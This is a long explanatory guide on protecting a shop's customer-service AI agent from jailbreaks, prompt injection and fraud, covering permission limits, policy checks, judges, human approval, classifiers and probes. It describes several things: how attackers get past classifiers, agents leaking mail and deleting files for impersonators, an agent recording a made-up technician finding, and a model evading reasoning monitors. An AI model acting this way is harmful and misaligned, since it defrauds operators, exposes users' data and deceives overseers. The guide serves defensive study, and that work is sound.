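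| Bounded Agents, data theft (Muruaga) | 75–100% | 0% | 8.6 points with a person approving risky actions, 13.9 without |

The gains may be smaller with models that already resist hidden instructions. The defence in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) cut attack success by about 93% in recorded runs of an older agent. In a small pilot with a live agent, the hidden instruction failed in all 20 runs even without a defence, so there was nothing to improve. The 33% figure for GPT-5.4 shows that some fairly recent models could still benefit a lot.

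Most of these designs trust the user, which is the larger problem for an operator worried about jailbreaks. Shi and colleagues say they assume the request is honest. If a fraudster asks for a refund to a new card, a model that writes rules to fit the request will allow it. AgentCap would also accept the card number, because it appears in the user's own message. Muruaga's system reduces tampering mostly by comparing each action with the task declared at the start, and a malicious user can declare whatever task suits the attack.

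Per-task privileges therefore have to operate inside a limit that the user cannot influence. Progent supports this with fixed rules that an organisation writes by hand and that apply before the generated ones. The shop should write its limits there as prohibitions, because if a fixed rule explicitly allows a call, Progent permits it without checking the narrower rules for the task.

### Permissions that are hard to predict

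Any system that grants permissions in advance will sometimes withhold one that the task needs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured how often this happens, using 600 invented office tasks and 15 permissions. Giving each agent only its department's permissions removed 27.9% of total permissions, weighted by risk. Adding a small classifier that predicted the required permissions from each task description raised this to 84.4%.

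That classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, and these mistakes account for some of the 84.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in only 11% but granted more unnecessary permissions. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a system fit for use should withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and rarely grant unnecessary ones. No setting of either model met both conditions. *Least-Privilege Auditing* similarly reports that at least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out.

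Better prediction may not remove the problem, because *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the permissions a task needs depend on how the agent decides to do it. For example, an agent reporting monthly sales could read a table of totals or every customer's order history. If it chooses the order history, its plan needs that access even though the report doesn't. The operator should therefore provide a less intrusive option, such as the table of totals, rather than simply approve whatever permissions the plan lists.

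Agents are poor at judging which permissions they need. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites AuthBench, a benchmark on which coding agents frequently left out permissions they needed and included ones they didn't.

People's instructions are often vague about permission too. *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer, Alice, who asks an agent for a flight under $250. She doesn't say whether the limit applies to the advertised fare or the final charge, or what the agent should do if every flight costs more.

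A 15% error rate is an annoyance if the agent can ask for the missing permission after a refusal and a person answers within a minute, but if the task runs overnight with nobody watching, 15% of the work is missing in the morning. An operator can reduce the damage by starting in a mode that only records what the rules would have blocked, as long as the limits based on the user's login are already in force.

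### Permitted actions that combine into harm

An agent can stay within every individual permission and still do something nobody would have allowed. In Wu and colleagues' example, one agent chooses a suitable morning flight, a second picks an economy ticket at $235, and a booking service adds $28 in taxes and seat fees. Each step looks acceptable, but Alice pays $263, which is over her limit. Checking the final charge against that limit just before paying would prevent this.

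Theft of data often follows the same pattern. An assistant may have good reason to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company, but it must not send those documents outside. Muruaga's system records what the agent has done in the session and keeps a list of combinations of actions that the agent must not complete. Once the agent has read something confidential, the system blocks outgoing email. In the tests, three to nine forbidden pairs, along with some longer sequences, were enough for each kind of work.

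The list has to be complete, though. On InjecAgent, another public collection of hidden-instruction attacks, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded. The list also can't stop a single harmful action that the agent is allowed to take. For this reason, 60.4% of InjecAgent's other attacks still worked. A forbidden refund is usually an action of this kind, so the shop still needs its checks on the order, the card and the amount.

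Forbidding combinations also blocks legitimate work. When Noyan tested such prohibitions without the classifier, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the risk-weighted permissions in three departments and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Rules can also conflict. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used their analysis program to check a sample customer-service policy and found that nobody could ever delete a customer record, because one rule required a permission that another excluded. An operator with more than a few such rules should check for conflicts before customers run into them.

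Muruaga's record also ends with the session, so an attacker can read a document in one session and send it in the next. To avoid this gap, the shop stores its refund totals with the customer's account. The shop's new limits also remove the dangerous combination of order records and mail, because the agent can now read only the orders of the customer it is serving and write only to that customer.

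### Agents that several people share

An assistant in a group chat may take requests from everyone there while using its owner's mailbox and files. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up agents like this in February 2026, using an open-source program called OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent had an owner, an email account, long-term memory and the ability to run commands on its own virtual machine. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents by email and on the chat service Discord, trying to make them misbehave.

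The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as nothing looked obviously harmful. One researcher complained about a lost email, said that time was short, and received a list of 124 emails with their senders and subjects. The agent then handed over the full text of nine messages that had nothing to do with the researcher. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email, but when the same researcher asked for the whole email, the agent forwarded it with the number, bank details and medical information included. The researchers had invented this data and planted it. In both cases the agent seems to have judged the request by how suspicious it looked, when it should have considered whether the person had any right to the mail.

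The agents could recognise their owners, but not reliably. When a researcher took the owner's display name in a channel the agent already knew, the agent noticed that the permanent Discord user ID was different and refused. *Agents of Chaos* reports that in a new channel, the agent accepted the false name and complied with requests to shut down, delete files and give someone else administrator access.

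Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored OpenClaw's security advice that its agents aren't meant for several users. They also gave the agents more freedom than the default settings allow. They aimed to show that such failures happen, and they report no rates. But the set-up is plausible, because a team's chat is an obvious place to put a helpful assistant. Siu and colleagues found that neither OpenClaw nor three related programs give the model a permanent user ID or a list of what the user may do. OpenClaw's security policy is written for a single trusted operator, so a team that shares an agent has to build the separation between users itself.

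To limit the agent's authority to that of the person it is serving, the program should identify each sender by a permanent ID and select that person's credentials before the model reads the message. If a colleague then asks for the owner's mail, the mail server will refuse, however urgent the request sounds. The agent's memory should also be separated by person, or notes from the owner's private conversations may turn up in answers to other people.

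Group chats are also difficult because everyone in the channel can read the reply. A manager who is allowed to see salaries shouldn't receive them in front of the whole team. The safe rule is for the assistant to use only the permissions that everyone in the channel has. If the channel includes an outside guest, this may leave the assistant with little more than public information, and the manager will have to ask about salaries in a private chat. Muruaga's system applies a similar rule when one agent passes work to another, giving the second agent only the access that both its own role and the first agent's authority allow.

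## Checking each action and withdrawing authority after misuse

An agent can misuse even a small amount of authority. Under its new limits, the shop's agent can still refund a parcel that arrived safely. A policy check, which is ordinary code outside the model, can stop some of this misuse by comparing each tool call with fixed rules before the call runs.

### One call through the policy check

When the model proposes a tool call, the program holds it until the check returns a decision. Because the check runs in the program, an attacker who has persuaded the model must still get past it. Operators rarely have to build this step from scratch; *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists several toolkits and coding agents, including LangChain and Anthropic's Claude Code, that already have a place to attach such a check.

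The check considers the tool, its arguments, the user's identity from the login and the account's history. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for someone's approval. When several rules apply to one call, the decision can depend on their order. *Agentao* (2026) describes a program for running agents that applies some prohibitions before the ordinary rules, so that a broad permission can't override them.

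The shop might start with two rules:

1. Refund an order only if it belongs to the logged-in customer, only to the card that paid, and for no more than the price. If the stated reason is that the parcel never arrived, the courier's record must not show a delivery.
2. If the refund would take the account's total for the last 30 days above €50, hold it until a member of staff approves.

Suppose a customer says an €18 mug never arrived, and the model requests the refund. The check finds her customer number on the order, no delivery in the courier's record and €12 of earlier refunds. The new total would be €30, so the check reserves the €18 and allows the call.

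A week later she asks for €15 back for a phone case. She tells the agent that the courier has admitted losing it, and the model attempts the refund. The total would be €45, which satisfies the second rule, but the check blocks the call under the first rule because the courier's record shows that the parcel reached her address on Tuesday. The check returns this reason to the model, which can offer to have staff investigate.

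Her story makes no difference because the check reads the courier's record directly. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested a similar case, in which an airline customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled the request correctly in all 16 runs with a check that read the booking database, and in at most one run in 16 without one.

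The customer can still later say that the phone case arrived broken. No record contradicts her, so the call passes the first rule and only the cap limits the loss.

An operator also has to decide what happens if the check crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call go ahead, which avoids needless blocks in an experiment. A shop should instead block payments when the check crashes, because otherwise an attacker could bypass the check by crashing it.

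### How well fixed rules work

Reddy and colleagues wrote four rules for a simulated airline whose tools would carry out any correctly formatted call, even one that broke the airline's policy. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the rules raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, because a forbidden cancellation counted as a failed task. A larger repeat of the experiment gave almost the same gain.

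Almost all of the improvement came from one rule about cancellations, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. A rule about baggage blocked 42 calls, only two of them correctly. Code enforces a rule reliably even when the rule is bad, so the operator should audit each rule separately.

The rules added no benefit for a retail agent whose tools already blocked forbidden calls. When the shop controls the system behind a tool, it is often better to put the rule in that system.

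A language model can do some of the work of writing the rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used one to turn written policies into rules, then used a program to test the rules for defects. Before testing, the model had turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that also blocked the two lookups the agent needed to authenticate anyone. Only 10 of the 79 candidate rules for an airline and 5 of the 53 for a retailer made it into the final sets.

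Among calls that changed something, those few rules cut the share that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% at the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% at the retailer. The airline's starting figure depends on a strict reading of a rule about customer confirmation. On a looser reading, it was 36.8%.

Yu and colleagues also ran rules on recorded conversations to see which legitimate calls they would have blocked. In a trial domain, one rule would have blocked 95.9% of one tool's calls in successful conversations. A shop can do the same with last month's chats before turning on a new rule.

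### A second model as judge

An operator can have a second model, called a judge, decide whether to allow each proposed call instead of using fixed rules. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tried both approaches on the retail agent they had attacked with persuasive customers. The fixed rules used the call's arguments, the database and earlier tool results. The judge also used the written policy, the whole conversation and a checklist for each tool. The table gives averages for six models.

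| | No check | Fixed rules | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that led to a forbidden or unauthorised action | 17.3% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
| Honest conversations with at least one blocked call | – | 2.6% | 24.7% |
| Honest requests completed | 92.7% | 95.6% | 85.9% |

The attack figures are lower than this benchmark's overall failure rates because they exclude conversations in which the agent resisted the attack but then failed to complete a permitted request.

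With only 17 underlying scenarios, the gap between 8.4% and 6.6% is too small to say which approach stops more attacks. The approaches differ much more in how they affect honest customers. In honest conversations, the fixed rules blocked only calls that the task didn't authorise, while the judge blocked 322 authorised calls. The judge let 175 through later, once the agent had completed a missing step such as asking for confirmation, but never approved the other 147.

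Unlike the fixed rules, the judge can use facts that appear only in the conversation. The fixed rules let the agent send a password reset link to a customer's verified address, even though she had said she could no longer open that inbox. The policy required manual recovery in that case, but nothing in the database showed that she had lost access. A shop can sometimes fix this by recording such facts in the database, for example with a "lost access" button that puts the account into manual recovery.

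Fixed rules are also faster than a model judge. The rules Yu and colleagues generated take microseconds, while the judge they built for comparison increased the average running time by 74%. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that a judge also adds a model usage fee to every decision.

A judge is itself a language model, so an attacker may be able to mislead it with unverified claims, as happened with Hu's monitors. In Claude Code, the judge sees only the user's messages and the proposed tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and tool results to try to keep the agent from persuading the judge.

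Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, it took a request to "clean up" some code as consent to overwrite a project's shared history.

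An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the same system on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a miss rate well above the reported 17%. Much of the difference came from file edits inside the project. Claude Code allows these edits without sending them to the judge, so the judge's error rate does not cover them.

Anthropic's design treats the user's words as evidence of consent, which makes sense when the user owns the computer and the files. In the shop, the user is a customer and the money belongs to someone else. If a customer writes "I authorise this refund", a judge built on the same principle could treat the message as a reason to allow the refund. The shop should instruct its judge to treat customers' messages as unverified claims. The judge should be able to block or hold calls that the fixed rules allow, but never to allow calls that the rules block.

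### Who has to approve

The person who approves an action should be the owner of whatever is at risk. If hidden text in a web page leads an assistant to try to send its user's files to a stranger, asking the user to confirm may prevent it, because the user doesn't want the files sent. But if a fraudster tries to get a €500 refund from a shop's agent, the shop should be the one to approve it, because asking the fraudster to confirm the refund offers no protection.

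A member of staff approves a large refund. The account owner approves a change to a customer's email address, and the request for approval should go to the old address, because the person in the chat may not be the owner.

The program should also tie each approval to the exact call. If the amount or the recipient changes after a staff member approves a refund, the approval no longer applies.

### How carefully people approve

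People approve almost everything when a program asks them often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. For stronger evidence, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The model judge blocked 89% of the same commands.

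Anthropic published this study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with the judge. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. But other research also finds that people approve too much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people reviewed an agent's actions as it worked and approved 40.3% of the prompts for actions that went too far. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do.

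Better prompts help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers review an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
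| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last step may also help, but with 20 people per prompt the difference could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues warn that real reviewers, who see unsafe requests much less often, may start approving requests out of habit.

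Staff who review a refund should see the order, the courier's record, the account's earlier refunds and the rule that held the refund for review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends showing whether the action can be undone. The shop should keep review requests rare. If a €50 cap produces 200 requests a day, nearly all honest, raising it to €80 might let staff check each remaining request more carefully.

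Even good reviewers approve some fraudulent requests, so refunds that staff approve need a total limit as well. If staff approved 24.2% of fraudulent requests, as in the best case above, a gang that asked for twenty €500 refunds would get about €2,400.

### Designs that trust the user

Many defences against hidden instructions separate what the user says from what the agent reads. CaMeL, a research design from 2025, makes the agent's plan depend only on the user's request. Material the agent reads later can supply a value, such as an address, but can't add a step to the plan. CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks this before a tool uses it. According to Yu and colleagues, CaMeL stopped every attack in its tests with some models, but the agents' task completion rate fell by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model.

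This gives little protection when the user is the attacker. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL assumes the user's first message is benign. So CaMeL, like AgentCap, would accept a new card number that a fraudster typed in, unless the shop had added a separate rule about cards.

*Sapien* (2026), which like Progent generates a policy for each task from the user's own request, has the same weakness.

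Fixed rules can also depend on this assumption. On a banking benchmark, Yu and colleagues found that seven of nine kinds of attack could be identified by checking whether the user had named the receiving account. Rules based on such checks blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But if the attacker is the user, he can name the account himself. The shop's rule about cards avoids this problem because it compares the card with the payment record, regardless of who supplied the number.

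*Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes screening the first message for signs of manipulation, such as a demand to ignore earlier instructions. That might catch a copied jailbreak, but a customer who falsely claims that her parcel is missing doesn't need to write anything like that.

Separating instructions from data is still useful when the attacker isn't the user. For example, a customer might hide instructions in a complaint that an employee asks an agent to summarise. CaMeL was built for this situation, where the user is trusted but the data isn't.

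### Permitted calls that add up to harm

Some violations can't be detected by checking any single call on its own. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a report, which it then tries to send to the auditor. Because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, a check that looks only at the sending call will allow it.

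To catch this, the program has to record what went into the file. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that treats every new file as containing everything the agent used to make it. This sometimes overstates what the file holds, but it never silently omits a sensitive source. When the record is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of treating the call as safe.

The monitor, used as a gate, reduced the share of attacks that ended in an unsafe action from 43.3% to 5.0% with one small model and from 48.3% to 5.8% with another. With each model, the agent completed four fewer of the 120 harmless tasks. Each check took about 24 milliseconds. The full monitor caught 86% of the violations that depended on several steps, but only 20% without its record of earlier events.

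The monitor also needs a record of every step. When the researchers hid part of the record, the monitor caught only 64% of those violations, and agents completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks because the gate blocked every "unknown". An operator whose agent uses tools on several outside services may not get a complete record.

Other actions are harmful because a required step has not happened first. In one test conversation from Hashemi Rad and colleagues, an agent told a customer which steps had to come before the shop would replace a damaged sofa without collecting it. The customer replied as though those steps were complete. The agent shipped a new sofa and entered a technician's finding of total loss as the reason, although no technician had visited. A rule requiring the technician's own report in the shop's records would have blocked the tool call. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*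 describes VIGIL, a research system that checks such requirements and where the values in a tool call came from.

Totals are easier to check than sequences, but the operator has to choose what to count. The shop's second rule counts refunds by account, so a fraudster with 20 accounts can take €1,000 a month. If all 20 accounts use one delivery address, a monthly limit of €100 per address would reduce the total to €100. Students in the same residence may also share an address, so the program should hold refunds above that limit for staff to review instead of blocking them.

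### Blocked calls as an alarm

Blocking a call doesn't make the model less likely to propose the next one, so an attacker can keep trying. But the operator can treat each blocked call as a sign that something may be wrong.

A block is stronger evidence of misuse when honest customers rarely trigger one. For the three strongest models that Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested, the fixed rules didn't block a single call in any honest conversation. With such a model and well-tested rules, even one block is worth investigating. The model judge stopped at least one call in about a quarter of honest conversations across the six models, which would overwhelm a shop's staff with false alarms.

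The absence of blocks is much weaker evidence of safety. With the same three models, the fixed rules blocked a call in only 2.1% to 4.8% of attacks. In most of the other attacks, the agent either refused without proposing a forbidden call or did something the rules allowed. The shop therefore also needs alarms based on what the agent has done, such as an unusual number of refunds in ten minutes or many order lookups from one account.

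According to Anthropic, Claude Code stops and asks the user for help after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the session. A shop could use a similar threshold, but should count blocks by account instead of by chat. The shop should also alert staff, since asking a malicious customer how to proceed won't help.

To investigate an alarm, staff need a log of each proposed call, its arguments, the logged-in user, the rule that applied, the decision and the result. The log should also identify the conversation and any memory entries that the agent read or wrote. The program has to write the log because an agent's own account may be false. In the sofa case, someone who read only the order record would have found a documented reason for the replacement.

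### How much faster detection saves

Under the old limit of 60 refunds an hour, a day of unnoticed misuse could cost the shop €720,000. Stopping the agent after 10 minutes would reduce the maximum loss to 10 refunds of €500 each, or €5,000.

That figure is correct only if the program spaces the refunds a minute apart. If it only counts them and resets the count every hour, an attacker can make all 60 in the first few minutes and take €30,000 before the alarm has any effect. If the count resets during those 10 minutes, the attacker can take €60,000. The shop also has to limit refunds over short periods to benefit from fast detection.

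The 10 minutes must cover both noticing the problem and stopping the refunds. An email to an employee who has gone home for the weekend won't stop them in time, so the program should suspend automatic refunds itself and send new requests to staff. An attacker might set off the alarm on purpose to delay other customers' refunds, but that is a much smaller loss than theft.

Once the shop has introduced its new caps, faster detection matters more for actions without a cap than for limiting financial losses. An agent that reads one order a second can expose 86,400 orders in a day but only 600 if the shop stops it within 10 minutes, although the shop can't undo the harm to those 600 customers.

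### Withdrawing authority and repairing the damage

The quickest way to stop further misuse is to block every refund with a rule at the top of the policy check. Changing the system prompt isn't enough, because the attacker has already persuaded the model to ignore its instructions. The shop should then revoke the agent's payment credential in the payment system. This also stops calls that bypass the check, including any made with a copy of the credential.

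Work the agent has already started may continue after its authority is revoked. The shop needs to cancel refunds waiting in a queue, as Meta cancelled the reset links after the Instagram takeovers, and end any sessions that still hold a valid credential. An operator should rehearse and time these steps, because a 10-minute alarm is much less useful if the revocation procedure takes an hour to find and carry out.

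The agent's memory is easier to overlook, but a false refund policy planted there can keep misleading the agent after the shop closes the attacker's account. The shop should save a copy of the memory for the investigation, then delete every entry that came from the attacker's conversations and any summaries the agent made from them. This requires a record of each entry's source. Without one, the safest choice is to restore a copy from before the attack, which also erases whatever the agent has learned about honest customers since then. The shop should also clean the memory of any other agent that received the false policy.

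Staff can then use the log to list the actions to reverse. Some are simple to reverse. Staff can restore an old email address, for instance, though they must also look for orders that someone placed while controlling the account. A refund is harder to recover after the payment system has sent it, so the shop can hold each refund for a day before sending the money. This gives staff a day to cancel a fraudulent refund, and honest customers may hardly notice because card refunds often take several days to arrive anyway.

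Staff shouldn't reverse every refund from the period of the attack, because many will have gone to honest customers. If the agent has disclosed information, the shop can only tell the people affected and help them protect their accounts.

Before it restores automatic refunds, the shop should add the attack to its tests, along with variations and a similar honest request. If the attack still produces a forbidden refund in the test copy, staff should keep handling refunds. Once the tests pass, the shop can issue a new credential and start again with a lower cap.

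## Making the model itself harder to jailbreak

Even with the shop's caps and fixed rules, the model still has to decide whether to believe a customer when no record confirms or contradicts her story. Within those limits, a model that is harder to fool loses the shop less money. Resistance to jailbreaks matters more to an operator who can't limit an agent so tightly, such as a company whose coding assistant has to run commands.

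Providers do most of this work, because only they can retrain the models they host or read those models' internal activity. The shop can choose a more resistant model, improve its system prompt and add a classifier that screens messages. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can do all of these things, including retraining the model and reading its internal activity, but has to pay for the training and testing.

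### Training the model to refuse actions

Nawal and colleagues found that training a model to write refusals reduces harmful tool calls in some models but not others, so researchers have begun to train on the actions themselves. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a training method from Microsoft Research. The agent first writes a plan. It can then write out a safety check, for example on whether the action is reversible, before it makes a tool call, refuses or answers. Refusing is a separate tool that ends the task, so the agent can't refuse and make a forbidden call in the same step, though it may have made one earlier.

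For each training task, the model makes four attempts. A second model compares them in pairs and picks the safer and more appropriate one in each pair. An attempt earns a point for each win and half a point for each tie, and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. Because the comparison covers every tool call, an attempt can lose over one unsafe step even when its final answer looks fine.

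Agarwal and colleagues trained four open-weight models and tested them on tasks from other collections, including AgentHarm. The last column shows how often malicious instructions in the user's message succeeded.

| Model (before → after training) | Refused harmful tasks | Refused harmless tasks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% |
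| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 31% → 26% |

Qwen2.5-7B became safer and refused only slightly more harmless tasks. Phi-4, which had been refusing almost half of the harmless tasks, became more useful but less safe. The results also depend heavily on chance. When the researchers repeated the Qwen2.5-7B training six times, the refusal rate on harmful tasks ranged from 75% to 94%, compared with 74% before training. An operator who trains a model this way therefore has to test the version it ends up with.

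The written safety check seems important. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained without it refused only 59% of harmful tasks. With the check, the model's turns grew about 50% longer, which adds to the running cost. Qwen3-4B's turns, however, became about a quarter as long because training cut its long reasoning. The check is only text the model writes, and nothing forces the next action to agree with it.

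Fewer tool calls don't always mean less harm. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B called the web tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it gave harmful answers to 64.5% of the rest from its own knowledge. A shop's agent can't pay a refund without calling a tool, so this problem mainly affects agents that give out information.

### Training in which instructions come first

Providers also train models to prioritize the operator's instructions over the user's and to treat text in documents as information instead of orders. OpenAI does part of this training with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that looks for ways to divert the model. The model learns to resist these attacks while still completing legitimate tasks.

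OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. It also resisted 99.79% of instructions hidden in outside material, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both the training and these tests involved GPT-Red, so attackers with other methods may do better. Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 contests. An attacker given 15 attempts per scenario had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

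This training helps when two instructions conflict, such as when a customer writes "ignore the refund rules". A customer who falsely says that the courier lost her parcel creates no such conflict, so a model could score almost perfectly on the override test and still refund her.

A model that firmly follows the operator's instructions will also follow them when they are wrong. If the shop's prompt gives the wrong deadline for returns, a customer may not be able to convince the agent of the right one, even with the correct policy in front of her.

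### Safety wording in the system prompt

Rewording the system prompt and tool descriptions is the easiest defence, and a few sentences can change an agent's behaviour as much as switching models. Nawal and colleagues tested a safety warning in the system prompt, a tool description that discouraged unsafe calls, and the two together. These changes reduced harmful calls by 14.2 percentage points on average. With both in place, the models still made the call for 6% to 72% of harmful requests, depending on the model.

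Instructions work better when they specify exactly when the model should stop. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, with and without a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For Astra, which had more training in careful action, the rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. But these tests didn't include a dishonest user, whose approval would not protect the shop.

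Agarwal and colleagues also gave MOSAIC's instructions and refusal tool to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without training either model. GPT-4o's harm score on AgentHarm fell from 31% to 7%, and GPT-5's fell from 11% to 6%. But GPT-4o also refused 19% of the harmless tasks and GPT-5 refused 24%, though neither had refused any before. That would be a serious drawback for a shop that expects nearly all its customers to be honest.

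An attacker who can make the model ignore a rule, such as the refund rule, may also be able to make it ignore the safety wording that supports the rule.

### Classifiers on messages and replies

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads what users send and what the main model writes, and blocks anything it classifies as dangerous. An attacker then has to get past both models with one message.

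*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how attackers got past an earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards, which used one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless text, so the input classifier didn't detect it. Others had the model answer in coded language, which looked harmless to an output classifier that couldn't see the question. Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it.

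Such disguises also make the main model less capable. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. This may hinder someone who wants help with weapons chemistry, but it would hardly affect a fraudster who wants a refund, because an agent needs little skill to issue one.

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair, so Anthropic put a first stage in front of it that needs less compute. The first stage checks everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In the newest version, the first stage monitors the main model's internal activity.

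Anthropic paid people to try to make each version answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
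| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with internal monitor | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is much clearer than the safety gain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but there would still be roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. No one in the paid programme found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions on either two-stage system. Expert attackers outside the programme found some that did so on the version without the internal monitor, after a lot of work with automated tools.

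### What false alarms cost

Providers can make a classifier catch more attacks by having it block more doubtful requests. Anthropic calls the harmless requests blocked this way a "safety margin". The US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its release, because it had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags ordinary coding and debugging more often.

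Providers can reduce false alarms after launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic gave the later Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin in cybersecurity, but it still had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch.

When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. An operator that uses this fallback should also test its agent with Opus 4.8, the weaker model, since an attacker might trigger the switch on purpose.

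A provider's classifiers may also not cover the kind of abuse an operator faces. The system in the table screens for weapons information. Anthropic says Fable 5's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams, although separate classifiers handle some of the topics they leave out. A customer who falsely reports a missing parcel is unlikely to trigger any of them.

The shop can add a classifier of its own. OpenAI offers gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that classifies content according to a policy the operator writes. The shop could use it to flag customers who claim to be staff or demand exceptions, without collecting any training data. OpenAI warns that the model can be slow and expensive to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples may be more accurate.

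### Monitors of internal activity

As a model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers at each layer. A probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned from examples of harmful and harmless conversations, then adds up the results to get a score. Since the model has already calculated the numbers, the probe needs almost no extra computation.

A single word can produce a misleadingly high score, so Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) during training. They also train the probe so that it can rate the opening of a conversation as harmless even if the conversation later turns harmful. In the finished system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the final decision combines both scores. Combining them works better than using either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different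 mistakes.

Building a probe requires access to a model's internals, so the shop can't add one to a model it uses through a provider's service. A probe is also specific to one model, so its builder has to retrain it when the model changes.

Some providers also monitor the model's written reasoning. OpenAI checks Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, which the company says takes significant computing power. These monitors mainly look for cases where the model exceeds its authority without a malicious user's involvement. According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT user may have to review an action before the agent continues, but if a program is calling the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops instead. A shop that builds on Astra therefore needs a plan for refunds that stop halfway.

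A model's written reasoning is becoming a less dependable signal of misbehavior. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A jailbreaker could try giving it the same instruction.

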